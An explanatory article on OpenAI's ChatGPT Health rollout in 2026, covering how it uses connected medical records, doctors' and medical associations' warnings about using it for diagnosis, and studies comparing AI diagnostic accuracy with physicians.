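# Doctors' warnings about relying on ChatGPT Health for diagnosis

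## What ChatGPT Health is and what changed in July 2026

ChatGPT Health is the part of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, where people can connect their medical records and health app data and ask questions that take this information into account. OpenAI announced it on 7 January 2026, tested it with a limited group for half a year, and began opening it to adults across the United States on 23 July. A user can ask it to explain a blood test, compare the result with earlier ones or draft questions for an appointment. OpenAI does not offer it for diagnosis, and doctors in the US and Europe have warned that people who use it that way may get wrong or inconsistent answers.

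### From a waitlist to a general rollout

In the January announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI described a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own chats, files and memory. Nothing from that space carried over into ordinary conversations, and when a user raised a health matter elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving there. Users on free and paid plans outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were eligible but had to join a waitlist. OpenAI expected to reach all users on the web and iOS "in the coming weeks", but did not do so until late July, and then only in the United States.

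By that time OpenAI had dropped the closed space for health conversations. It reported in its July launch text, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), that among people with early access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside that space. Someone planning the week's meals, for instance, would mention a food allergy and had no reason to go elsewhere first. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation if the user allows it, and the Health section in the sidebar is mainly for managing accounts and viewing records and trends. OpenAI also renamed the product "Health in ChatGPT", as EMARKETER noted in *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, though much of the press still uses the old name.

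The July rollout covered logged-in users aged 18 and over on the web and iOS, with either the Free plan or the paid Go, Plus and Pro plans. The age limit is a little unclear, because OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, also describes a control that parents can use to turn the feature off for linked teen accounts.

OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. That is roughly 30% more than in January, when the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The count includes everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, not just users of ChatGPT Health, and OpenAI's examples of such questions range from lab results to building a healthier routine, so nobody outside the company can tell from it how many people ask what disease they have. The 70% figure comes only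 from early users, many of whom had presumably signed up because the product interested them. It is good evidence of where people talk about their health, but weak evidence of what they ask.

### What a user connects, and how it reaches an answer

To set up ChatGPT Health, the user opens Health in the sidebar and chooses what to connect. There are three main sources. Medical records come from supported US hospital systems and can include lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. The user releases them by signing in to the provider's patient portal. One Medical, a chain of primary-care clinics, and Function Health, which sells lab tests, connect in a similar way. Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data, supplies sleep, activity and workout data, along with anything other devices share with it, such as an Oura ring or a Garmin watch.

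Syncing takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history. The user then reviews a list of conditions, medications and family history, removing what no longer applies and adding what is missing. This step matters because connected information can be incomplete or out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a medication that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Corrections change only the profile inside ChatGPT, not the hospital's record.

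After that, the user can ask questions. At launch, ChatGPT requested permission each time before it used connected data, unless the user had chosen to always allow it. For connections made since 14 September, ChatGPT by default uses the data when relevant without asking, except for sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to somebody else. OpenAI justified the change in its *ChatGPT release notes* by saying that more than 70% of ChatGPT Health users had already turned the requests off. (This figure is separate from the 70% of conversations mentioned above.) Since 28 September, a user can also select a single chart or lab record and get an explanation without typing a question, and ChatGPT may send an update unprompted when new records arrive. A patient can therefore get an explanation of a test result before the doctor has called.

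ChatGPT uses connected data "when relevant", so a given answer may not take a person's records into account. When that happens, OpenAI advises adding "@Health" to the message, which makes ChatGPT more likely to use them. Connecting data is optional. MacRumors reported in *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Now Rolling Out to U.S. Users* (2026) that the Health section also answers questions from people who have linked no records.

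OpenAI says that it does not use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its models or target advertising, and that it deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. HIPAA, the US law that protects patient records held by doctors and insurers, does not cover consumer health apps, as Fortune explained in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). One report from late November, Faisal's *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (2026), contradicts OpenAI's help page from earlier that month. It says each user's training setting determines whether conversations that use health data can be used for training, so users who object to this may want to check the setting.

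### How a language model produces an answer

The AI behind ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes an answer piece by piece from learned probabilities. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or a fragment of one. Given all the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If *c* stands for everything the model has in front of it at the start (the question, the earlier conversation, any health data that ChatGPT has pulled in), then the probability of a particular answer with tokens *t₁* to *tₙ* is

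P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, which is why an early turn in an answer shapes what follows.

The probabilities come from training. The developer runs the model on an enormous body of text, including medical text, and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next token. Further training teaches it to give answers that score well with human or automatic graders, and for health questions OpenAI has also used feedback from physicians. Current models can write out intermediate working before they reply, and can search the web. Both give them more material to base the reply on, but they still generate it token by token.

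Suppose a 34-year-old woman writes that she is always tired and gets out of breath on the stairs, and the model has begun its answer with "A common cause of this is". It might give "iron" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "poor", as in poor sleep, a probability of 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The 0.5 measures how well "iron" continues the text, not the chance that this woman is short of iron. A likely next word often matches a likely diagnosis because the training text contains a lot of sound medicine and mentions common causes often. This is a large part of why language models can be good at medical questions, but the procedure doesn't guarantee a match.

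Connecting records changes *c* but not the model. If the records include the woman's last blood count and it shows low haemoglobin, answers that fit that result become more probable. A drug she stopped taking in spring also shifts the probabilities if it is still on her medication list.

### Which models have answered since July

Because ChatGPT Health now works inside ordinary conversations, the model that answers is whichever one runs ChatGPT's chat at the time, and OpenAI has changed it several times since the launch. These were the standard models on each plan:

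| From (2026) | Free plan | Plus and Pro plans |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated |
| 7–8 October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| 23 November | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol, chat version |

OpenAI announced the August change in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Luna was the smallest model of the GPT-5.6 family. In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, The Decoder objected that people who do not pay had lost access to the company's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant. Both claims can be true, and the answer someone gets about a worrying symptom depends in part on their plan. Even paying subscribers to Go have had the same Luna model as free users since October.

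The latest change came in late November, when OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chat, with better image understanding and web research (Levytam, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, 2026). The gain on medical questions is doubtful. Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026), a German summary of OpenAI's own test results, reported far fewer false statements on the kinds of questions where users had flagged mistakes, but an error rate similar to GPT-6 Sol's on difficult medical questions. OpenAI conceded that these tests do not show how often errors occur in everyday use.

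OpenAI replaces its models so often that it is hard to make general claims about how accurate "ChatGPT" is. A study takes months to run and publish, and the model it tested has often been replaced by the time it appears. The published error rates may then be too high for the current model, or they may still hold, as the GPT-6.2 results suggest for hard medical questions. Finding out which is true requires testing the current model.

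### Where people can use it now

ChatGPT Health remains limited to the United States. On 17 November Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) listed the versions OpenAI was planning and found no date for users in other countries. The Android version came within days, as Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026). It takes its data from Health Connect, Google's counterpart to Apple Health, and the same expansion brought the feature to ChatGPT's desktop app and to Dots, OpenAI's personal assistant, still for US adults only, according to Faisal. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *ChatGPT навчився працювати з медичними даними, але функція доступна не всім* (2026), pointed to strict rules on handling medical data to explain why Europe is excluded.

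A patient in Munich or Leeds who asks about a rash is therefore using ordinary ChatGPT, but the difference is smaller than the product names suggest. OpenAI released GPT-6 worldwide, so the patient can get the same model as an American on the same plan, and can still type in a lab value or upload a photo of the report. The patient doesn't have the automatic link to records, and so has neither the benefit of a fuller history nor the risk of an outdated one. Warnings about how the model reasons apply in both Europe and the United States, while those about connected data apply only in the United States for now.

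### Diagnosis, differential diagnosis and triage

A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement of which condition explains a patient's symptoms, history, examination and tests. To reach one, the clinician works with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the case, ordered by likelihood and danger. For example, if a 55-year-old man has a burning pain in his chest after dinner, acid reflux may well be the most likely cause. A heart attack is less likely but could kill him within hours, so it goes near the top of the list. The doctor checks for it early by recording the heart's electrical activity and testing the blood for signs of damage to the heart muscle.

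Triage means deciding how soon and where a person needs care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. It does not require a finished diagnosis. Nobody has ruled out a heart problem in this man, so sending him to hospital is a sound decision, and telling him that he has reflux and can stay at home is poor advice, even if he does turn out to have reflux.

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and does not replace it. On its help page, the company says it does not intend the tool "for diagnosis or treatment" and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately. In the July launch text, OpenAI adds that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and encourages users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. At the January launch, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review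 Test Results, Diets* (2026) that the tool was meant to stop short of "formal diagnoses".

The word "formal" is an important qualifier there. A chatbot cannot examine anyone, and it does not enter diagnoses in hospital records. But a woman who asks what her tiredness and low haemoglobin mean together is asking for a differential diagnosis, whether or not she knows the term, and a language model will usually give her one. OpenAI uses disclaimers to tell her how to treat the answer, but to her it is still a diagnosis. The product also involves triage. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users had at launch, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

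## What doctors and medical bodies said after the rollout

Two days after OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to adults across the United States, health and AI experts discussed its pros and cons in CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). Odoğlu's *ChatGPT sağlık hizmeti vermeye başlıyor* (2026) summarised the report for Turkish readers the same day. According to that summary, the experts attributed the heavy demand to how hard it can be to get medical care. They warned that AI models sometimes give wrong, misleading or even dangerous medical guidance, and agreed that a doctor should check whatever a user learns from them. Odoğlu does not give the experts' names or professions, so it is unclear how many were doctors.

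Named clinicians and medical bodies have made similar points, though few were reacting to the July rollout. Several spoke earlier, after OpenAI announced the product in January. Others, especially in Europe, were talking about chatbots in general. Their statements are still relevant to ChatGPT Health because ordinary ChatGPT runs on the same models, but they include little about the effect of connecting medical records.

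### The first weeks

The launch came a day after a lawsuit whose plaintiff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026), claimed that OpenAI was giving people dangerous medical advice and wanted a California court to block the product until outside auditors had confirmed its safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* describes what appears to be the same plaintiff, a Florida pastor who claims that ChatGPT's "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" led him to delay care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which nearly killed him. At the time of the launch this was only one side's account, and it concerns advice given before the rollout, most likely by ordinary ChatGPT.

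OpenAI described its AI as "better than clinician level", The Next Web reported, but states on its help page that the tool is not for diagnosis. Both can be true, because a model may outperform doctors on written cases and still be unsafe for a patient to rely on alone. But a user who has heard OpenAI's claim may be less likely to heed the disclaimer.

The Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body that advises on medical policy, warned about chatbots as OpenAI was rolling out ChatGPT Health in the US. It said they could confuse people, undermine their trust in GPs and other health workers, and make it harder for them to make informed decisions, according to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*. Almost three in ten Britons already use chatbots for health advice. They cannot yet use ChatGPT Health, so the Academy's concern is about chatbots in general.

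In March, Haxton (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia's news magazine, that 46% of Australians had recently used an AI tool for health advice and that patients' low awareness of the risks was causing concern. Haxton noted that ChatGPT Health was not yet available in Australia.

Not all the early coverage was hostile. Sakalić (2026) recalled in *Umetna inteligenca namesto zdravnika?*, published in the Slovenian newspaper Primorske novice, that patients used to wait weeks for a doctor to explain a blood test or a scan. Sakalić wrote that language models are surprisingly good at putting medical jargon into plain words and can explain what haemoglobin measures or what HbA1c, a long-term marker of blood sugar, indicates. Sakalić advised readers to treat the chatbot as a well-read friend who points them in the right direction, not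 as a personal doctor.

*AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, published in The Conversation on 4 August 2026, is even more favourable to the chatbot. It says that AI is very good at diagnosis, and that doctors are better at weighing treatment options and tailoring care to the person. In the earlier example of the tired woman with low haemoglobin, a chatbot may be right that she is short of iron, but somebody still has to decide whether tablets are enough and whether to look for a source of bleeding. If the article is right, a warning that covers only wrong diagnoses leaves out these later decisions, where a patient may need a doctor more.

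### An oncologist on frightened patients

Lyubov Simeonova, a medical oncologist in Bulgaria, sees patients who have no good reason to come, whereas the Florida pastor says a chatbot kept him away from a doctor. She told the broadcaster bTV that almost all patients check their symptoms online before an appointment, according to Zdrave.net's *Медици* (14 September 2026). Some are young women who have lost a little more blood than usual during a period and imagine that they have lung cancer. They go straight to an oncologist without a scan because of something they have read, which also adds to their stress.

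Simeonova accepts that AI can help people reach a doctor sooner and speed up a diagnosis. But she said it can also lead people away from care, because a diagnosis can look more frightening than it is and make a patient unwilling to see a doctor at all. The same alarming answer may therefore send one person to a specialist needlessly and keep another at home, a difference researchers would miss if they looked only at what the chatbot recommended.

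In her view, the danger starts when patients decide to treat themselves. AI can supply basic information, but that is not a diagnosis, let alone a treatment, and it does not replace a specialist. She was more positive about doctors using AI as a second pair of eyes. She was speaking about AI and online platforms in general, since Bulgarians cannot use ChatGPT Health.

Her account is good evidence that such patients exist, but not of how common they are. An oncologist sees people who were frightened enough to book an appointment, but not those a chatbot correctly reassured, and she sees those it wrongly reassured only later, if at all. Most doctors' stories about chatbots have this limitation, whether they are favorable or critical.

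### What medical associations advise

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, encourages patients to use chatbots within limits. *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*, by O'Reilly, set out the AMA's position before the rollout: people should use chatbots to "learn, compare and prepare for care", not as a substitute for personalised medical guidance. O'Reilly also writes of the "amazing power" of these tools.

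The Czech Medical Society (ČLS JEP) addressed doctors as well as patients in its position paper, *Využívání generativní umělé inteligence a velkých jazykových modelů pacienty*. The paper also predates the rollout but names ChatGPT Health as an example of a language model that its maker presents as a health assistant. The society wanted to define what such tools are for, what their limits are and how clinicians should deal with patients who bring in a chatbot's output. It gave three reasons: protecting patients, preserving the role of clinical judgement, and keeping doctors from rejecting AI users out of hand. The last reason places a demand on the society's own members. A patient who expects a scolding may not mention the chatbot, and the doctor then cannot correct a wrong answer.

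Family doctors have been more critical. Kenny Lin, a physician who blogs for the American Academy of Family Physicians, titled a 30 March post *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. He cited an editorial by another doctor, Joel Selanikio, who had argued in 2025 that AI was speeding up an older trend of "patients bypassing physicians to diagnose and treat themselves". In this account, the trend began with over-the-counter drugs and search engines, and Lin thought ChatGPT Health had strengthened it.

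Yet Lin also listed low-stakes uses in which chatbots can help, including translating jargon and brainstorming possible causes. Brainstorming causes is close to asking for a differential diagnosis. The difference is mostly whether the patient then takes the list to an appointment or makes their own diagnosis by picking the most likely cause and staying at home.

Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, said that "a lot of that information is misinformation" and that this undermines trust between patients and physicians, as Caesar (2026) reported on 11 February in *Ready or not, 'ChatGPT Health' has entered the exam room*. She added that with AI it is hard to know who generated the information and where the science behind it comes from. This concern applies even to a correct answer, because a chatbot may draw on many texts without naming any of them, whereas a patient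 can see who produced a hospital leaflet.

Liotta (2026) reported on 22 January that the product had divided doctors in Australia. The article, *ChatGPT Health*, appeared on the news site of the country's college of GPs.

### Doctors who welcome the tool

Jordan Dale, chief medical information officer and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas, wants his patients to use ChatGPT Health, as long as they show him the chat. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), published on 21 September, he explained that AI answers go wrong when patients leave out context. Showing a doctor the chat partly addresses this problem, because the doctor can see what the patient asked and what they forgot to mention, as well as the conclusion. It doesn't help patients who have no appointment.

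*‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* (Jeffries, 2026) reported on 21 October that Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai, two of the best-known US hospitals, have also been adapting to patients who come in with questions and diagnoses from AI. That is a sign of how common such patients have become, though hospitals would have to adapt to them whether the AI's answers were good or bad.

Peter Chang, who teaches radiology and computer science at the University of California, Irvine, called the product a "step in the right direction" towards more personalised care. He said this before the rollout, in Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data*, where he also told users to take any medical advice from AI with a grain of salt. He was optimistic because of the connected records, the one feature that most of the critics were not discussing.

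The surgeon Sina Bari also welcomed ChatGPT Health, although ChatGPT had misled one of his patients. Bari, who works on healthcare AI at the company iMerit, told the story to TechCrunch, and the Slovenian magazine Računalniške novice relayed it on 15 January. After Bari suggested a medication, the patient showed him a ChatGPT transcript that gave a 45% risk of pulmonary embolism from it. Bari found that the figure came from a narrow group of tuberculosis patients and did not apply to this patient.

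The chatbot had not necessarily invented anything. The mistake was about the base rate, which is how common a condition is among people like the patient. Suppose that 1% of the people who take the drug belong to the high-risk group, and that everyone else has a risk of 0.1% (these numbers are invented). Across all users of the drug, the risk is then

0.01 × 45% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.55%

For a patient outside the group, the correct figure is 0.1%, and the transcript's figure is 450 times that. Checking it against its source would not have helped, because the same figure appears there. Connected records might prevent some such errors by showing that a patient does not have tuberculosis, but only if the model uses them.

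### Which warnings research can test

These statements contain several claims that call for different kinds of evidence. The table uses two terms from triage research. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than it needs.

| Warning | Can research test it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Answers can be wrong | Yes | Compare the chatbot's answers with known diagnoses |
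| Answers vary | Yes | Ask the same question many times and compare the advice |
| The chatbot cannot examine a patient | The fact is plain, but its cost is testable | Remove examination findings from a case and measure the loss of accuracy |
| Reassurance delays care | Yes, with effort | Count under-triage, then follow what patients do |
| Alarming answers cause needless worry | Yes, with effort | Count over-triage, then measure worry and visits |
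| Chatbots weaken trust in doctors | In part | Survey patients over time |
| Clinicians and patients must have the final say | No | It is a judgement about responsibility |

Everyone, including OpenAI, accepts that answers can be wrong. The dispute is about how often they are wrong, in what kinds of cases, and compared with what. Burnell's "a lot" is a claim about frequency, which a single anecdote cannot support. The comparison matters because a person who cannot get an appointment may otherwise turn to a search engine or get no advice at all. The experts in the CBS report linked the demand for chatbots to poor access to care.

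The software's answers vary because it usually picks each word by a weighted random draw. Much of this variation is harmless, since two explanations of a cholesterol result can differ in every sentence and still contain the same advice. It becomes a medical problem when the advice changes from going to hospital in one answer to waiting in the next, so a useful test has to compare the advice rather than the wording.

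Dale's point about missing context and Simeonova's about patients who have had no scan both concern information that never reaches the model, but the remedies differ. A patient can name a forgotten medication if asked, or the connected records may list it. But a patient cannot type what a doctor would feel when pressing on a tender abdomen, and if nobody has done a scan, there is no result to connect.

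Claims about delay and worry are harder to settle because they depend on both what the chatbot advises and what people then do. Researchers can use written cases to measure the advice, but not how people respond to it. A patient may ignore bad reassurance and go to hospital anyway, or may have planned to stay at home before asking. To show that the pastor's chatbot delayed his care, his lawyers would need to establish what he would have done without it. Anyone estimating the harm across millions of users would face the same problem.

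Surveys can measure whether trust in doctors is falling, but they can't easily show whether chatbots are the cause. Losing trust is serious if a chatbot leads someone to question a good treatment, as happened with Bari's patient, but a patient is better off if the chatbot prompts a question that uncovers a doctor's mistake.

### Who should have the last word

Some of the firmest statements are about responsibility, so accuracy scores can't refute them. Dhruv Khullar, a physician, worries about people handing over their agency to AI models. "Clinicians and patients always need to be the final arbiters of care", he said, as quoted in *Gen Z, ChatGPT Health, and the 15-minute visit* (Caesar, 26 February 2026). Khullar also mentions that the models are fallible, but one could accept his conclusion even for a model that made fewer mistakes than doctors, on the grounds that a person should decide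 what happens to their own body and that a professional should answer for the advice.

Lloyd Minor, dean of Stanford's medical school, was stricter than Lin, who listed low-stakes uses. Before the rollout, Minor said in PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* that people should never rely on a language model alone, even for "a smaller decision about your health". The two may disagree less than it seems, because Minor objects to relying on "just" the model. For a small question, a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box might be enough of a second source.

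Ligia Kornowska, of Poland's AI in Health Coalition, would put more of the burden on regulation. She told the Polish outlet XYZ, in *ChatGPT Health*, that a ban on asking chatbots about health would be extreme and practically unworkable. She proposed instead that patients use validated algorithms under their own doctor's supervision. Europe has rules for certified medical AI, but how they apply to a general chatbot is still unsettled. Odoğlu observed that, for now, users are responsible for making the right decision and seeing a doctor. The plaintiff in California wants the court to shift some of that responsibility to OpenAI.

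This disagreement matters in practice because "see a doctor" is sound advice for a patient who can see one next week, but less useful to a patient who turned to a chatbot because no appointment was available. The second patient may be helped most by a good answer and harmed most by a bad one.

### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

Doctors have an interest in this debate because they stand to lose visits, income and some of their authority if patients bypass them, as Selanikio described. When they advise people to consult a doctor, they are also recommending their own services. The AMA and the Canadian Medical Association represent the profession, so they share this interest. It is a reason to examine their evidence, but it doesn't make the warnings wrong. Doctors also see consequences of bad advice that an AI company may never hear about.

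Doctors' statements don't always serve their business interests. Simeonova complained about patients who came to her unnecessarily, and a specialist who wanted only more business would have little reason to discourage them. The AMA recommends chatbots for learning, and Lin grants that they can suggest possible causes. Because chatbots compete with doctors, these concessions deserve some extra weight.

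OpenAI profits if people trust the product, and it uses physicians' feedback to improve its health answers, so a doctor who has worked with the company should disclose that when praising the product. Bari works for an AI company, which may have influenced his welcome of ChatGPT Health but makes his story about the misled patient more credible. Kornowska co-founded a venture called Data Lake, and she stands to gain from her own proposal if Data Lake benefits when health systems adopt certified AI. Dale's interest is weaker because he works for a hospital, but part of his job is to make AI succeed there.

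These interests matter most for judgements about responsibility, where readers have little besides the speaker's reasoning to rely on. Researchers can use cases with known diagnoses to check whether ChatGPT misses heart attacks, regardless of who gave the warning.

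## How well AI diagnoses when it has the full case

Language models now diagnose many difficult written cases better than general doctors do. In two studies that Science published in April and October 2026, AI outperformed physicians on case reports that a medical journal had chosen for their difficulty and on the records of emergency patients. These results count against any blanket warning that AI is bad at diagnosis. But in both studies, the AI could use the notes of clinicians who had already questioned and examined the patient and run tests. Someone typing symptoms into a phone usually has much less information to give it.

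### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft announced its October study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study tested MAI-DxO, a system that guides a language model through a diagnosis step by step. On very hard cases, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

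Most earlier tests gave the model a finished summary of the case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft, describes a test in which the model has to request information as it goes. The test turns 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exchanges. The participant, an AI or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and that antibiotics have not helped. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

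A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file and releases only what the participant asks for. It gives the result of a chest scan if the participant orders one, but it doesn't interpret the result, and it refuses vague requests. If the original doctors never ran a test, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case. The researchers added this feature because a reply of "not available" had been a clue that participants were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

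A third model, the Judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, roughly meaning that the patient would get the same treatment. An answer that names the right disease but misses a secondary detail scores four, while one that names the right kind of disease but the wrong cause scores three and counts as incorrect. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 answers, they disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

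MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest conditions, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The remaining two watch costs and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. Within MAI-DxO, the same model considered from the first round poisons available in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it.

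### Who the physicians were

For the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors from the US and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same chat interface as the AI but could not look anything up, because the original cases are online. They got only 20% of the cases right. Doctors don't normally work under these restrictions, so the comparison was open to the objection that it was unfair to them.

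The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported that general physicians in the *Science* version of the study scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. Access to references therefore added 14 percentage points, but the AI still scored 47 points higher than physicians who had them.

The study included no specialists, however. In a real hospital, cases this hard go to a specialist or a team, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 pointed out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The 36% is the score of generalists working alone on cases that a journal published because they were difficult, so it doesn't show how often doctors err in ordinary practice. The emergency cases are a fairer guide. The doctors did better on those, but the AI still led by 33 points.

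Nori and colleagues also could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that isn't there, because none of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless condition. This gap matters more for people at home. A system that tends to diagnose rare illnesses may do very well on the journal's cases but could do badly with the Bulgarian oncologist's patients, who had bled a little more than usual and feared cancer.

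There is also some risk that the answers were in the models' training data. For the preprint, the researchers held back the 56 newest cases, most published after the training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest. That is reassuring about the older models, but the Science version also used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which may have been trained on more recent text, so the check could be weaker for them.

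The simulation also did not show what happens to patients, as EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Emergency patients, from their records

The April study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. It used real patients from that same hospital, although the AI had no contact with them. The 2024 preprint had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

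For the preprint they chose 79 emergency patients at random. The model and two experienced physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from the record as it stood at three moments. Two other physicians then graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and in more than 80% of cases they could not tell whether the author was human. These are the shares of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

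| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the published paper covers 76 cases and has similar triage figures of 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

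The model's lead over the better physician was widest at triage, when the least information was available. AI apparently copes with limited information better than doctors do, but even at triage, hospital staff had already seen the patient and decided what was worth recording. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they had only text to work from, when they would normally have seen and spoken to the patient.

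The task was narrower than some of the publicity suggested. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the model had given second opinions on the diagnosis and had not managed patients or decided anything in real time. Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this. Emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about whether the patient can safely go home.

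### What "78% accurate" means

Brodeur and colleagues also gave an early version of o1 the full text of 143 hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model's list of diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, which The Conversation quotes as an accuracy rate of 78%. The right diagnosis was at the top of the list in 52% of cases. A doctor can work with a list that ranks the right diagnosis fourth, but a patient who read only the first item would have been wrong almost half the time. These cases were far harder than most people's.

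The preprint includes a less publicised result on dangerous conditions. For a set of teaching cases, experts had listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at first contact. The model typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians. With only 18 usable cases, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. Still, this comparison is the closest to what worries doctors about chatbots, and it doesn't show the large lead that the model has elsewhere.

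Researchers at Harvard and the Mass General Brigham hospitals found that language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but performed poorly at producing a differential, according to HealthDay's (2026) report on their JAMA Network Open study. The team ran the study in 2025 on 29 vignettes, or short written cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

They scored the models in five areas of clinical reasoning and combined the results in a way that punishes unevenness. Picture the five scores as distances along five evenly spaced spokes, with lines joining the ends. The overall score is the area of that shape as a share of the largest possible area. With scores *r₁* to *r₅* between 0 and 1, this comes to

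(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

A hypothetical model that scores 0.9 in four categories and 0.2 in differential diagnosis would average 0.76, but its radar chart would cover only about 0.56 of the maximum area. The lower number arguably better reflects how useful the model is to patients, because early in an illness a list of possible diagnoses is all anyone can offer them.

The two teams' results on differential diagnoses look contradictory, perhaps partly because they graded the lists differently. Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit to any list that included the right answer. A stricter grader would also check whether the list covered the other conditions a doctor should rule out.

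### Choosing a treatment

The essay in The Conversation that rated doctors above AI at weighing treatments is by Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia. (The essay predates the rollout. The August version was a reprint, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV had carried it on 1 June as *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*.)

Parsons imagines two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Both can have treatment now, which risks incontinence and sexual problems, or regular monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to wait, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a greater threat than the tumour, so his doctor recommends monitoring. A chatbot could give both men the options and the statistics, but their doctors know each man's health and preferences.

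The example is persuasive about what a good decision requires, but it doesn't measure who makes better decisions. Marcus could tell a chatbot that he can't live with the uncertainty, and Tomás's heart failure would probably be in his connected records. The chatbot wouldn't have known them for years, but no study that Parsons cites measures how much difference that makes.

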